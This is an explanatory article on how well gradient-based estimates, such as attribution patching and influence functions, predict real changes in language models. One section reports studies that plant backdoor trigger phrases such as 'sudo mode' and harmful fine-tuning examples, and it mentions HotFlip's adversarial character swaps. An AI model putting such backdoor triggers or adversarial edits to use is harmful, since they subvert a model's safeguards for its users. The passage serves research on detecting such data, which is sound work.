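# How reliable gradient-based estimates are for studying and steering large language models

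## What a gradient estimate is and how it can be checked

A gradient-based estimate is a quick prediction of what would happen if someone changed one part of a neural network, its training data or its input. Researchers who study large language models use these estimates because making every change and measuring its result would take too long. The estimates come from calculus, which also explains many of the cases where they are wrong.

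A language model is a numerical function. It takes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many experiments still use), and outputs a score for every token that could come next. *Weights* are the settings that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. *Activations* are the intermediate results that the model computes for one prompt, layer by layer. Researchers sort them into components, such as attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP neurons, each of which is a single number in the blocks between the attention layers. A *forward pass* is one run from input to output.

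The *loss* is a single number that measures how badly the model's scores fit the text. It is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next, and training lowers it through many small adjustments to the weights. Most of what follows also applies to any other single number computed from the output, such as the difference between the scores of two candidate answers.

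A *gradient* is a list of rates, one for each weight, activation or input. Each rate is how fast the loss changes as that number changes slightly. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, the rate is 2. The naive way to compute a gradient is to change each number slightly in turn and rerun the model. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) points out that this takes a number of runs proportional to the length of the list. The method is therefore impractical for a model with billions of weights.

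The *backward pass* avoids the reruns. In a toy network with an input of 2, a weight of 3 produces an activation of 6, and a second weight of 0.5 turns that into an output of 3. The target is 1, and the loss is the squared error, (3 − 1)² = 4. The backward pass starts at the output, where the loss changes at a rate of 2 · (3 − 1) = 4 per unit of output. The output is half the activation, so the rate for the activation is 4 · 0.5 = 2. The activation is three times the input, so the rate for the input is 2 · 3 = 6. The rate for a weight is the number it multiplies times the rate for the number it produces, which gives 4 · 6 = 24 for the second weight and 2 · 2 = 4 for the first. Each rate reuses the one just downstream of it, so nothing is computed twice, and the same method works for a network with billions of numbers. A backward pass takes only a small multiple of the compute of a forward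 pass, but it covers only one output number, so a different output needs another pass.

### One formula, three uses

All the estimates in this field share a form:

estimated change = gradient · step

The dot means multiplying each rate by the distance its number moves, then adding up the results. In the toy network, lowering the activation from 6 to 5 gives an estimated change in loss of 2 · (−1) = −2. Rerunning the network with the activation at 5 measures the change directly. The loss is then 2.25, a real change of −1.75. The estimate is called *first-order* because it follows the slope at the starting point in a straight line, and it is exact only where the function is also a straight line along the step.

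The simplest use of a gradient estimate is to predict the effect of replacing an activation. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". To find where the model represents who gave the bag, a researcher runs the second prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the first, and measures how much the score for "Mary" rises relative to the score for "John". This method, called *activation patching*, requires a forward pass for each component tested. Testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes about 120,000 passes.

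*Attribution patching* is a first-order estimate of the same effect. The step is the difference between the two activations, and the gradient comes from a backward pass on the second prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once, which Nanda reckons cuts the computation by a factor of about 30,000 in the GPT-2 XL case. Patching each component directly becomes impractical with larger models and smaller components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. A serious study would average over many pairs of prompts.

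Token swaps fit the formula less well because there are no small swaps, since half of one token and half of another is not text. A model represents a token as a row of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary, so exchanging token *a* for token *b* lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The estimated change is the rate for *b* minus the rate for *a*. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to fool text classifiers by altering single characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto switched the predicted label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position. Measuring the effects directly requires running the model on each altered text. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of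 50,000, that takes about a million runs, and another million after the first swap is made. Greedy coordinate gradient, a prompt search that a later section examines, uses the same kind of estimate to shortlist swaps.

For training data, the number that changes is an example's weight in the total loss, which is separate from the model's weights. This weight is normally 1, and removing the example sets it to 0. An *influence function* estimates the effect of that removal on the trained model's output. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) notes that such methods amount to a first-order expansion in these example weights. The rate is harder to find than in the other two uses because changing one example's weight changes all of the trained model's weights. Calculating that change requires curvature as well as gradients; the next section gives the formula.

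The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to leave it out and retrain the model. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) observe in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* that doing this for every example requires one training run per example. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports attribution scores for 80 million training examples, so checking them all this way would require 80 million training runs, which is impractical for a language model.

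### The same curve, missed and exaggerated

The function tanh, which neural networks have long used inside their neurons, shows how far off a first-order estimate can be. It rises steeply through zero and flattens out towards 1 on the right and −1 on the left. Its slope at any point x is 1 − tanh²(x).

| Step | Slope at the start | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 0.0099 | −0.03 | −0.995 |
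| 0 to 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.995 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0997 |

At 3 the curve is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero and the estimate misses almost all of a change that spans nearly the whole upper half of the curve. At 0 the curve is steepest, and extending that slope for three units gives three times the actual change, because the slope at 0 contains no information about the curve levelling off. The estimate for the short step is within half a percent of the actual change.

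The two long steps run between the same two points in opposite directions, so the real changes are equal in size and opposite in sign. The estimates, however, differ in size by a factor of about 100, so the starting point matters. Researchers who use attribution patching can choose either starting point. Nanda starts from the altered prompt and patches in activations from the original, while Kramár and colleagues do the reverse.

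Real models have flat stretches like this. An attention head uses a function called softmax to spread its attention over earlier tokens. Softmax saturates much as tanh does once one token takes nearly all the attention. Kramár and colleagues found many components in Pythia-12B, an open language model, whose real effects were large but whose estimated effects were small, and traced many of these misses to saturated attention.

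### Yardsticks

Papers use several measures of agreement, which favor different qualities in an estimate. *Relative error* is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the real effect. For the tanh step from 3 to 0 it is 97%, and for the step from 0 to 3 it is 201%. The measure treats underestimates and overestimates unequally. If an estimate has the right sign but is too small, its relative error can't exceed 100%, even when it misses almost the entire effect, while the error of an overestimate has no upper limit.

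*Rank correlation* compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values and ignores their sizes. It is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Spearman's version uses the differences in rank, and Kendall's uses the number of pairs in the right order. *Precision among the top k* is the share of the k items with the highest estimates that are also among the k items with the largest true values. The invented figures below apply these measures to two sets of estimates.

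| Component | Real effect | Estimates that are all doubled | Estimates with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| B | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *Mean relative error* | | 100% | 19% |
| *Spearman rank correlation* | | 1 | 0 |
| *Precision among the top 2* | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The doubled estimates rank all five components correctly, although every magnitude is wrong. The other set is exact for four of the five components, but its Spearman rank correlation is zero because it moves the most important component from first place to last. Its Kendall rank correlation is 0.2. The doubled estimates are therefore more useful for deciding which component to examine first. Neither set is reliable for predicting how much the output will change, though the second would give the right answer for four components.

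Papers also define relative error differently, so their figures may not be comparable. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, divide the average error on the five components with the largest real effects by the range of the real effects. If the range is the largest effect minus the smallest, the doubled column has a relative error of 58% under this definition instead of 100%.

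Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and Kramár and colleagues recommend testing them by actually patching each component, starting with the highest estimate. This catches exaggerated effects, though it wastes some runs, but it misses underestimated components if the checking stops before it reaches them. Zhang and Wang give an example from GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task, an attention head that ranks 7th by activation patching. Attribution patching underestimates its effect 4.4-fold and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 estimates would not have tested it.

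Retraining a model once per training example is impractical, so estimates of each example's influence have to be checked another way. Park and colleagues proposed the *linear datamodeling score*. The experimenter draws random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records its output on a chosen test question. The attribution method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, averaged over test questions.

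Suppose a method gives four training examples, *a* to *d*, the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0. Adding the scores in each subset gives predictions of 8 for {*a*, *b*}, 6 for {*a*, *c*}, 4 for {*b*, *c*} and 1 for {*c*, *d*}. If models retrained on these subsets output 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, the method has the middle two in the wrong order, and its own score, the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs, is 0.8.

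Park and colleagues estimate that computing the score takes 100 to 500 retrained models in practice, which is far fewer than one per example but still far more than anyone would retrain for a large language model. The score is a rank correlation, so it cannot detect when every estimate is twice as large as it should be. It also tests sums over large groups of examples, so a method can score well and still be wrong about the document it ranks highest.

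### Where the disagreement comes from

When an estimate and a direct measurement differ, the cause may be the length of the step, shortcuts taken to save computation, or an error in the measurement.

In the tanh example, the slope and the measurement are both exact, so the error is purely of the first kind and comes from the curve bending between the two points. For a smooth function and a short enough step, this error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter. Zhang and Wang derive the corresponding formula for attribution patching. Consistent with this, Nanda found that in GPT-2 Small the estimates tracked activation patching well for the outputs of single attention heads, but badly for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Replacing the residual stream at some position is a very big step because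 it replaces everything the model has computed there so far.

Computational shortcuts matter most for estimates about training data, because the formula for these includes curvature. For a model with a billion weights, the full curvature matrix has a billion times a billion entries. The matrix is too large to store or invert, so practical methods substitute something smaller. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced along with their score, treats the model as a linear function of its weights. It then compresses each gradient into a much shorter list by random projection, which means taking randomly weighted sums of its entries.

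Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, measured what each of these steps does to the scores, using a classifier with 200 parameters, small enough to retrain without each example in turn. They compared training examples that were identical to the test question, whose removal ought to matter, with unrelated ones. The straight-line step inflated the influence of the identical examples by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, but they still stood out from the unrelated ones. In the real influences, an identical example at the 5th percentile of its group had 1.66 times the influence of an unrelated example at the 95th percentile of its own, and after the straight-line step the ratio was still 1.49. This experiment roughly reproduces the doubled column of the table above.

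Compression did more damage. The ratio fell to 1.11 when gradients were compressed to half their length, to 0.89 at a quarter and to 0.42 at a tenth. Below 1 the groups overlap, and an unrelated example can outscore a relevant one. These exact fractions probably don't carry over to language models, because the safe amount of compression depends on the strength of the signal, and the main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples. But the damage comes entirely from compression, so a better linear approximation would not repair it.

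The measurement itself is also affected by chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data give somewhat different outputs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the variance from this randomness with the variance from the choice of training subset. The ratio of the first to the second was 0.19 for BERT, an early language model, on a question-answering dataset, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. It was 3.43 for a small image classifier, which means that most of the difference between two retrained classifiers came from the randomness in training rather than from their data.

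Noise of this kind drags down the measured agreement of every method, good or bad. If λ is the noise ratio and the experimenter averages R retrainings per subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The formula is for ordinary correlation, but Vary and colleagues show that rank correlation behaves much the same. For the image classifier, a flawless attribution method would score only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, it would score about 0.85 with one. A low score in a published comparison is therefore partly due to the limited number of retrainings. Vary and colleagues could remove most of the noise's effect on the score by estimating its size from as few as two retrainings per subset.

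Worse, averaging may not settle what the right answer is. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) imagine two suspect training examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing the other raises it by a full point, but only in one training run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but someone who will train once should remove the first, while someone who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the second. No single ranking serves both people, so whether an attribution method ranked the examples correctly depends on how many models the person will train and how they will choose among them.

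Activation patching has no such randomness, so it gives the same result every time when the weights and both prompts are fixed. The result still depends on which second prompt the researcher picks and which output number they measure. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe many variants in the literature and little consensus on either choice.

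The direct measurement can also be accurate and still misleading. GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. If a researcher patches the main head, the backups compensate, so the output may hardly change. A first-order estimate uses only the slope at the start, before the backups have fully compensated, so it will probably flag the main head as important. Nanda counts this as something of an advantage. The estimate is wrong as a prediction of the patching result, but it would be more useful to a researcher looking for the head that normally performs the task.

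## Do influence functions predict what retraining does?

An influence function uses only the finished model to estimate how retraining without a given example would change it. Statisticians developed the method for small models in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to machine learning. It predicts retraining well for simple models such as logistic regression. For neural networks, the versions that are practical to compute poorly predict the effect of removing one example and do somewhat better for large random groups. A newer version that needs much more compute predicts the effect of removing such groups almost exactly.

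### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over n examples as small as possible. Write R(θ) for this average and θ̂ for the weights where it is lowest. To find out what one example z contributes, Koh and Liang add its loss once more, multiplied by a small factor ε, so that training now minimises

R(θ) + ε · L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it.

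At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction. The new weights, θ̂ + Δ, must therefore satisfy

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. If Δ is small, the gradient of R at the new weights is roughly its gradient at the old weights plus the curvature times Δ. The gradient at the old weights is zero, because training ended at a minimum, and the curvature is the Hessian matrix H. The term with ε is already small, so evaluating it at the old weights adds only an error of order ε². That leaves

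H · Δ + ε · ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, the matrix that undoes multiplication by it. Putting in ε = −1/n and multiplying by the gradient of some output f gives the influence formula:

estimated change in f = (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing an example shifts the weights, but the shift is limited because it raises the loss on the other examples. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply that loss rises in each direction. The estimated shift is therefore large in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

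The derivation assumes that θ̂ is a true minimum. If it isn't, ∇R(θ̂) isn't zero, and further training would move the weights even with the full dataset. The derivation also requires an invertible Hessian, which means the loss must curve in every direction. Along a flat direction, the loss doesn't determine where the weights settle. The change in the example's weight must also be tiny, because the derivation drops every term in ε².

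The mean of a list of numbers is a model with a single weight, θ, so we can check the formula by hand. Suppose the list is {1, 2, 3, 4, 10} and the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, θ̂ = 4. The gradient for x is θ̂ − x, which is −6 for the number 10, and the curvature is 1. The formula estimates that removing 10 will shift the mean by (1/5) · (−6) = −1.2. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2.5, so the actual shift is −1.5. The estimate is too small in magnitude because removing 10 also removes a fifth of the curvature, which the formula does not account for. Dividing −1.2 by the remaining curvature of 0.8 gives the correct shift of −1.5.

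Removing 4 as well as 10 leaves the estimate at −1.2, because 4 sits exactly on the mean and its gradient is zero. The mean of the remaining {1, 2, 3} is 2, so the real shift is −2. Once 10 is gone, 4 lies above the mean of the other numbers and pulls it up, but this can't be seen from any gradient at the starting point. Removing one document from a dataset of a million takes away about a millionth of the curvature, so this kind of error is negligible. It matters again when large groups are removed, and perhaps for rare topics where a few documents supply most of the curvature in some direction.

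Koh and Liang compared the formula with leave-one-out retraining for a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They then tested a convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not reached a minimum of the loss. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. However, after removing each image, they continued training from the trained weights for 30,000 steps rather than retraining from scratch.

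### What the shortcuts give up

Large networks violate these assumptions because training usually stops before a minimum, and the loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. *Damping* deals with this by adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Suppose a gradient has a component of 1 along a direction with a curvature of 0.001. Dividing by the curvature gives a step of 1,000, but adding λ = 0.01 first reduces the step to about 91. Where the curvature is 10, the step is about 0.1 either way. Damping therefore hardly affects directions of high curvature but shrinks the estimated step in flat ones, even if retraining would move the weights a long way there. If λ is much larger than every curvature, the curvature no longer matters and the formula reduces to the dot product of two gradients.

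Researchers usually combine damping with the *Gauss-Newton* matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the weights. This rules out negative curvature for the usual losses, but it leaves out the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights.

Koh and Liang never build the full Hessian, because a *Hessian-vector product*, the curvature along one direction, takes about as much computation as a gradient. LiSSA, one of the methods they use, needs only these products. To find H⁻¹v, it starts from r = v and repeatedly replaces r with v + r − H · r. With v = 1 and a curvature of 0.5, r goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2, which is 1/0.5. With a curvature of 0.01, the right answer is 100, but r reaches only about 64 after 100 rounds. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping. Zhu and Cangelosi note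 that LiSSA often needs thousands of rounds.

K-FAC avoids the rounds by simplifying the matrix. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces this matrix with two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and treats a layer's inputs as unrelated to its output gradients. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each of them from actual gradients. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the directions are wrong, more data won't correct them.

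Storage is another obstacle, since a single gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, according to *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026). *Gradient projection* reduces this, but TRAK's random version can lose a lot, as the experiment with a 200-parameter classifier showed. Heo and colleagues instead use EK-FAC and the directions in which the training gradients vary most, and store only each number's sign and a shared scale. On GPT-2, their scores predicted retraining better than rival compression methods did, with a sixteenth of the storage. But any projection fixes in advance which directions to keep, so a later query about unusual behaviour may depend on directions that were discarded.

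*Normalisation* rescales the scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) subtracts the average score for a test input and divides by the standard deviation. This keeps the order, but the scores no longer predict how far the output will move. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients can also change the order. Suppose a query has gradient (1, 0) and two training examples have gradients (6, 8) and (0.9, 0.1). Their dot products with the query are 6 and 0.9, which become 0.6 and 0.99 after division by the lengths. If the curvature is the same in both directions, removing the first example has the larger estimated effect, but the second is more specifically related to the query. Dividing by the lengths prevents a few examples with huge gradients from topping every list, but the list no longer ranks examples by predicted effect.

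### Retraining or nudging the finished model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining to five sources. Two are ordinary errors: the formula follows a straight line where the real response curves, and methods such as LiSSA find H⁻¹ only roughly. The rest are differences between the procedures:

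- Retraining starts from the initial weights, while the formula describes a small move away from the finished ones. A network has many good minima, so these can lead to different places.
- Damping is equivalent to a penalty on distance from the finished weights, and retraining has no such penalty.
- If the model hadn't reached a minimum, longer training changes it for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

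Bae and colleagues then defined a procedure that does match the damped formula, the *proximal Bregman response*. It starts from the finished weights and minimises

mismatch with the finished model's predictions − ε · loss on the example + (λ/2) · (distance from the finished weights)²

The mismatch term averages a Bregman divergence over the training data. For each example, this is the loss at the new prediction minus a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old prediction. It is zero when the predictions haven't changed, so the finished model counts as optimal even if its training stopped early. The procedure makes the model worse at one example while changing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible. This is closer to making a finished model forget an example than to training a model that never saw it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped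 Gauss-Newton formula as an exact influence for this objective rather than an approximation for the original one.

Bae and colleagues tested this by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of several networks. The table gives the correlation between influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retrained from the initial weights | Retrained from the finished weights | Proximal Bregman response |
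|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions give only rough correlations. The correlation of −0.55 has a corresponding rank correlation of 0.01, so a few extreme examples probably produced it. Still, the estimates don't reliably match either kind of retraining. They do match the proximal response for every network, though LeNet's rank correlation there is only 0.52. Koh and Liang's 0.86 isn't directly comparable, because they removed the images with the largest estimated influence. Removing a random image has a smaller effect, which is harder to distinguish from other changes. In a two-layer transformer trained on a small language dataset, unfinished training contributed most to the mismatch.

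Whether this makes influence functions useful depends on the task. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled or unusually influential examples doesn't require an exact prediction of retraining. A developer who plans to filter a dataset and train again does need that prediction, so for them a close match with the proximal response only confirms that the calculation was done properly.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) set out to estimate the proximal response and used EK-FAC to study language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Later papers mostly treat this EK-FAC estimator as the baseline to improve on.

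### Poor results on seven-billion-parameter models

The strongest negative evidence on large language models comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They scored the training examples with LiSSA, DataInf (a faster approximation), and a plain dot product of gradients. For comparison, they also used representation similarity, which needs no gradients and ranks training examples by how closely the model's activations on them resemble its activations on the query.

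The training data for one task mixed 20 harmful examples with benign ones. With 230 benign examples in the mix, the fine-tuned Llama-2 gave harmful answers to about 90% of new harmful prompts, so the 20 examples clearly mattered. In another task, the right answer was a training example of the same class as the query, such as the same emotion or type of arithmetic problem. The last task used backdoors (phrases such as "sudo mode" that unlock harmful answers), and the right answer was an example with the same phrase as the query. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked example for Llama-2 was a right one.

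| Task | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 20 benign | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 harmful, 60 benign | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 harmful, 230 benign | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammatical transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
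| One backdoor phrase | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Five backdoor phrases | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

A random pick from 250 examples would be harmful 8% of the time, so 0.1% is far below chance. Perhaps a few benign examples with large gradients ranked first for nearly every query, in which case normalisation might have helped. On Mistral with 230 benign examples, the top pick by representation similarity was nearly always harmful, but the top 20 contained only 16% of the harmful examples.

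Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to three causes, one of which is approximation error. When the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, adding a damping term λ makes its inverse nearly the same as multiplication by 1/λ, so the scores are nearly proportional to gradient dot products. The close agreement between LiSSA and the dot product fits this explanation. But Li and colleagues illustrate it with simulated random matrices, and the scores depend on the curvature in the directions where real gradients lie. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found that the output's gradient in a small regression network had almost no component in the flat directions. If fine-tuned language models are similar, a better approximation of the curvature could still improve the scores.

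Another cause is uncertain convergence. The accuracy of DataInf and of the dot product fluctuated across fine-tuning checkpoints, and it isn't clear which checkpoint, if any, is close enough to a minimum.

The most fundamental cause, in their view, is that changes in the weights don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on harmful examples and on benign ones moved its weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers by 91 percentage points and the benign ones by a quarter of a point. This argument is weak because the influence formula doesn't rank examples by that distance. It multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the output, so two changes of equal length in different directions can have very different estimated effects.

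The way the methods were tested is also a problem. Li and colleagues didn't remove the top-ranked examples and retrain, but they did fine-tune new models on the examples that each method selected. The examples chosen by influence methods produced worse models on the emotion and grammar tasks and equally good ones on arithmetic. The scores in the table, however, count only examples from the same category as correct. Koh and Liang found many training images that shared a test image's label and still made the model worse at classifying it. In one of their networks, some of the most helpful images for recognising a fish were photographs of dogs. A test that rewards resemblance therefore favours representation similarity. These objections don't help someone who needs to find the harmful documents in a fine-tuning set, a use that a later section examines. For that purpose, the table is a fair warning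 about these three methods.

### Differentiating through the training run

The influence formula uses only the finished weights. *Unrolled differentiation* instead follows the effect of removing an example through every step of training. At each step, the change in the weights so far is multiplied by 1 minus the product of the step size and the curvature. If the example is in the current batch, its gradient adds a further change. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that the method doesn't depend on the model having converged. However, the naive version has to store the weights from every step.

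Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that if training settles into a local minimum and the step size shrinks in a suitable way, the unrolled result approaches the influence formula plus a part that lies along flat directions. Their proof doesn't require a unique minimum, which was the least realistic assumption behind the formula. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 0.9 late in training.

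*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that reduces the compute needed for unrolling by dividing the training run into a few segments. SOURCE treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each segment and estimates them with EK-FAC from a few saved checkpoints. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much compute as ordinary EK-FAC influence.

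Bae and colleagues compared linear datamodeling scores across regression, image and text tasks, including GPT-2 on the WikiText-2 collection of Wikipedia text. For each task, they retrained at least five times on each of 100 random subsets of the training data. With checkpoints from a single training run, SOURCE scored higher than EK-FAC influence and the other methods they tried. On models trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, EK-FAC influence scored lower than TracIn, a simpler method that uses no curvature, and SOURCE still scored highest.

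They also tested the top of the ranking, where the datamodeling score can miss errors. For each of 100 test images or texts that a model classified correctly, they removed the highest-ranked training examples, retrained the model, and checked whether the prediction became wrong. Removing the examples that SOURCE ranked highest made more predictions wrong than removing those chosen by competing methods.

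Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, computed the unrolled gradient exactly. Their method runs training forward, then works backward through its steps and adds up how much each example's weight contributed at each one. When they removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data and retrained, MAGIC's datamodeling score was 0.96, against about 0.25 for the best existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. The pattern was the same for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, where MAGIC scored close to 1. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes correctly, whereas TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude.

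MAGIC is also a first-order estimate, so its accuracy shows that a straight-line approximation is good enough when only 1% of the data is removed. Most of the error in methods that use less compute must therefore come from their other approximations, or from the fact that they estimate an average over training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom held the initial weights and the order of the examples fixed, both in the estimate and in the retraining. EK-FAC can't use that information as MAGIC does, so part of the gap between their scores comes from the choice of test. MAGIC's scores fall as the share of data removed grows to 20%, for the same reason that the estimate for the mean got worse when the 4 was removed too.

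Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. The training process also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the gradient only a little. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point often fixes this, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data in those early steps.

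Kreer and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian in another way. They repeatedly add noise to the finished model's weights, while gradient steps and a pull towards the original weights keep them from drifting far. Each time, they record the loss on every training example and on the query. They estimate the effect of removing an example as the covariance between its loss and the query's. If the weight changes that raise the loss on an example also raise it on the query, the model probably relies on shared knowledge for both, and removing the example would raise the query's loss.

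For the five numbers, this calculation gives the same result as the influence formula. With the loss from before, the disturbed mean varies around 4 with a variance of 1/5. The covariance between the loss on the number 10 and the mean is −6 · (1/5) = −1.2, which matches the earlier estimate. In models where the loss isn't a parabola, the covariance also includes higher-order effects that the formula misses.

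Kreer and colleagues report that their scores predict the results of retraining as well as the best classical influence functions do. The method works for any differentiable architecture and can score every pair of tokens at once. In Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, it linked "She" with its French translation "elle", and "3" with "three". For a large number of queries about whole documents, EK-FAC needs less computation because its most demanding step runs only once. The covariance depends on how strong the noise is and how firmly the model is held in place. No established rule exists for choosing either setting, and different choices define influence differently.

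### The reference moves too

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that much of the criticism of influence functions is based on a wrong expectation. Training is partly random, so retraining without a document produces one of a range of possible models, and they therefore describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". An attribution method can predict how removing the document shifts that range, but not which model the next run will produce.

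Suppose the loss on a question varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing one document raises it by 0.0001 on average. To make that difference twice as large as its standard error, a researcher would have to train about 80,000 models with the document and 80,000 without it. If removing a group of documents raised the loss by 0.01, eight of each would be enough. This is why the datamodeling score uses large subsets, and it probably explains much of the sharp drop that Bae and colleagues saw in every method's score, including SOURCE's, when they removed a single example.

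In a toy regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found a training point whose removal hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. The datamodeling score measures only effects on the average, so finding such a point would not improve a method's score. They propose variants of the score that compare whole distributions.

This defence works for questions about a training recipe, but not for explaining why a specific model already in use gave a particular answer. Fixing the randomness, as MAGIC does, suits that question better, provided the developer has kept a complete record of the training run.

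### Documents that repeat each other

Suppose two documents state the same fact and a model needs only one of them to learn it. The model loses the fact only if both are removed. Leave-one-out retraining would therefore give each document a score of zero, even without noise, and an estimator that reproduced those scores perfectly would fail to identify either document as a source of the fact. In the example with five numbers, the separate effects also don't add up to the joint effect, though the gap is smaller. Removing 10 alone shifts the mean by −1.5 and removing 4 alone doesn't shift it, but removing both shifts it by −2.

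The usual training loss makes this worse for gradient methods. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the gradient of the loss on a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. At p = 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without the factor. The model is sure of facts that many documents repeat, so the gradients on the words that state them almost vanish.

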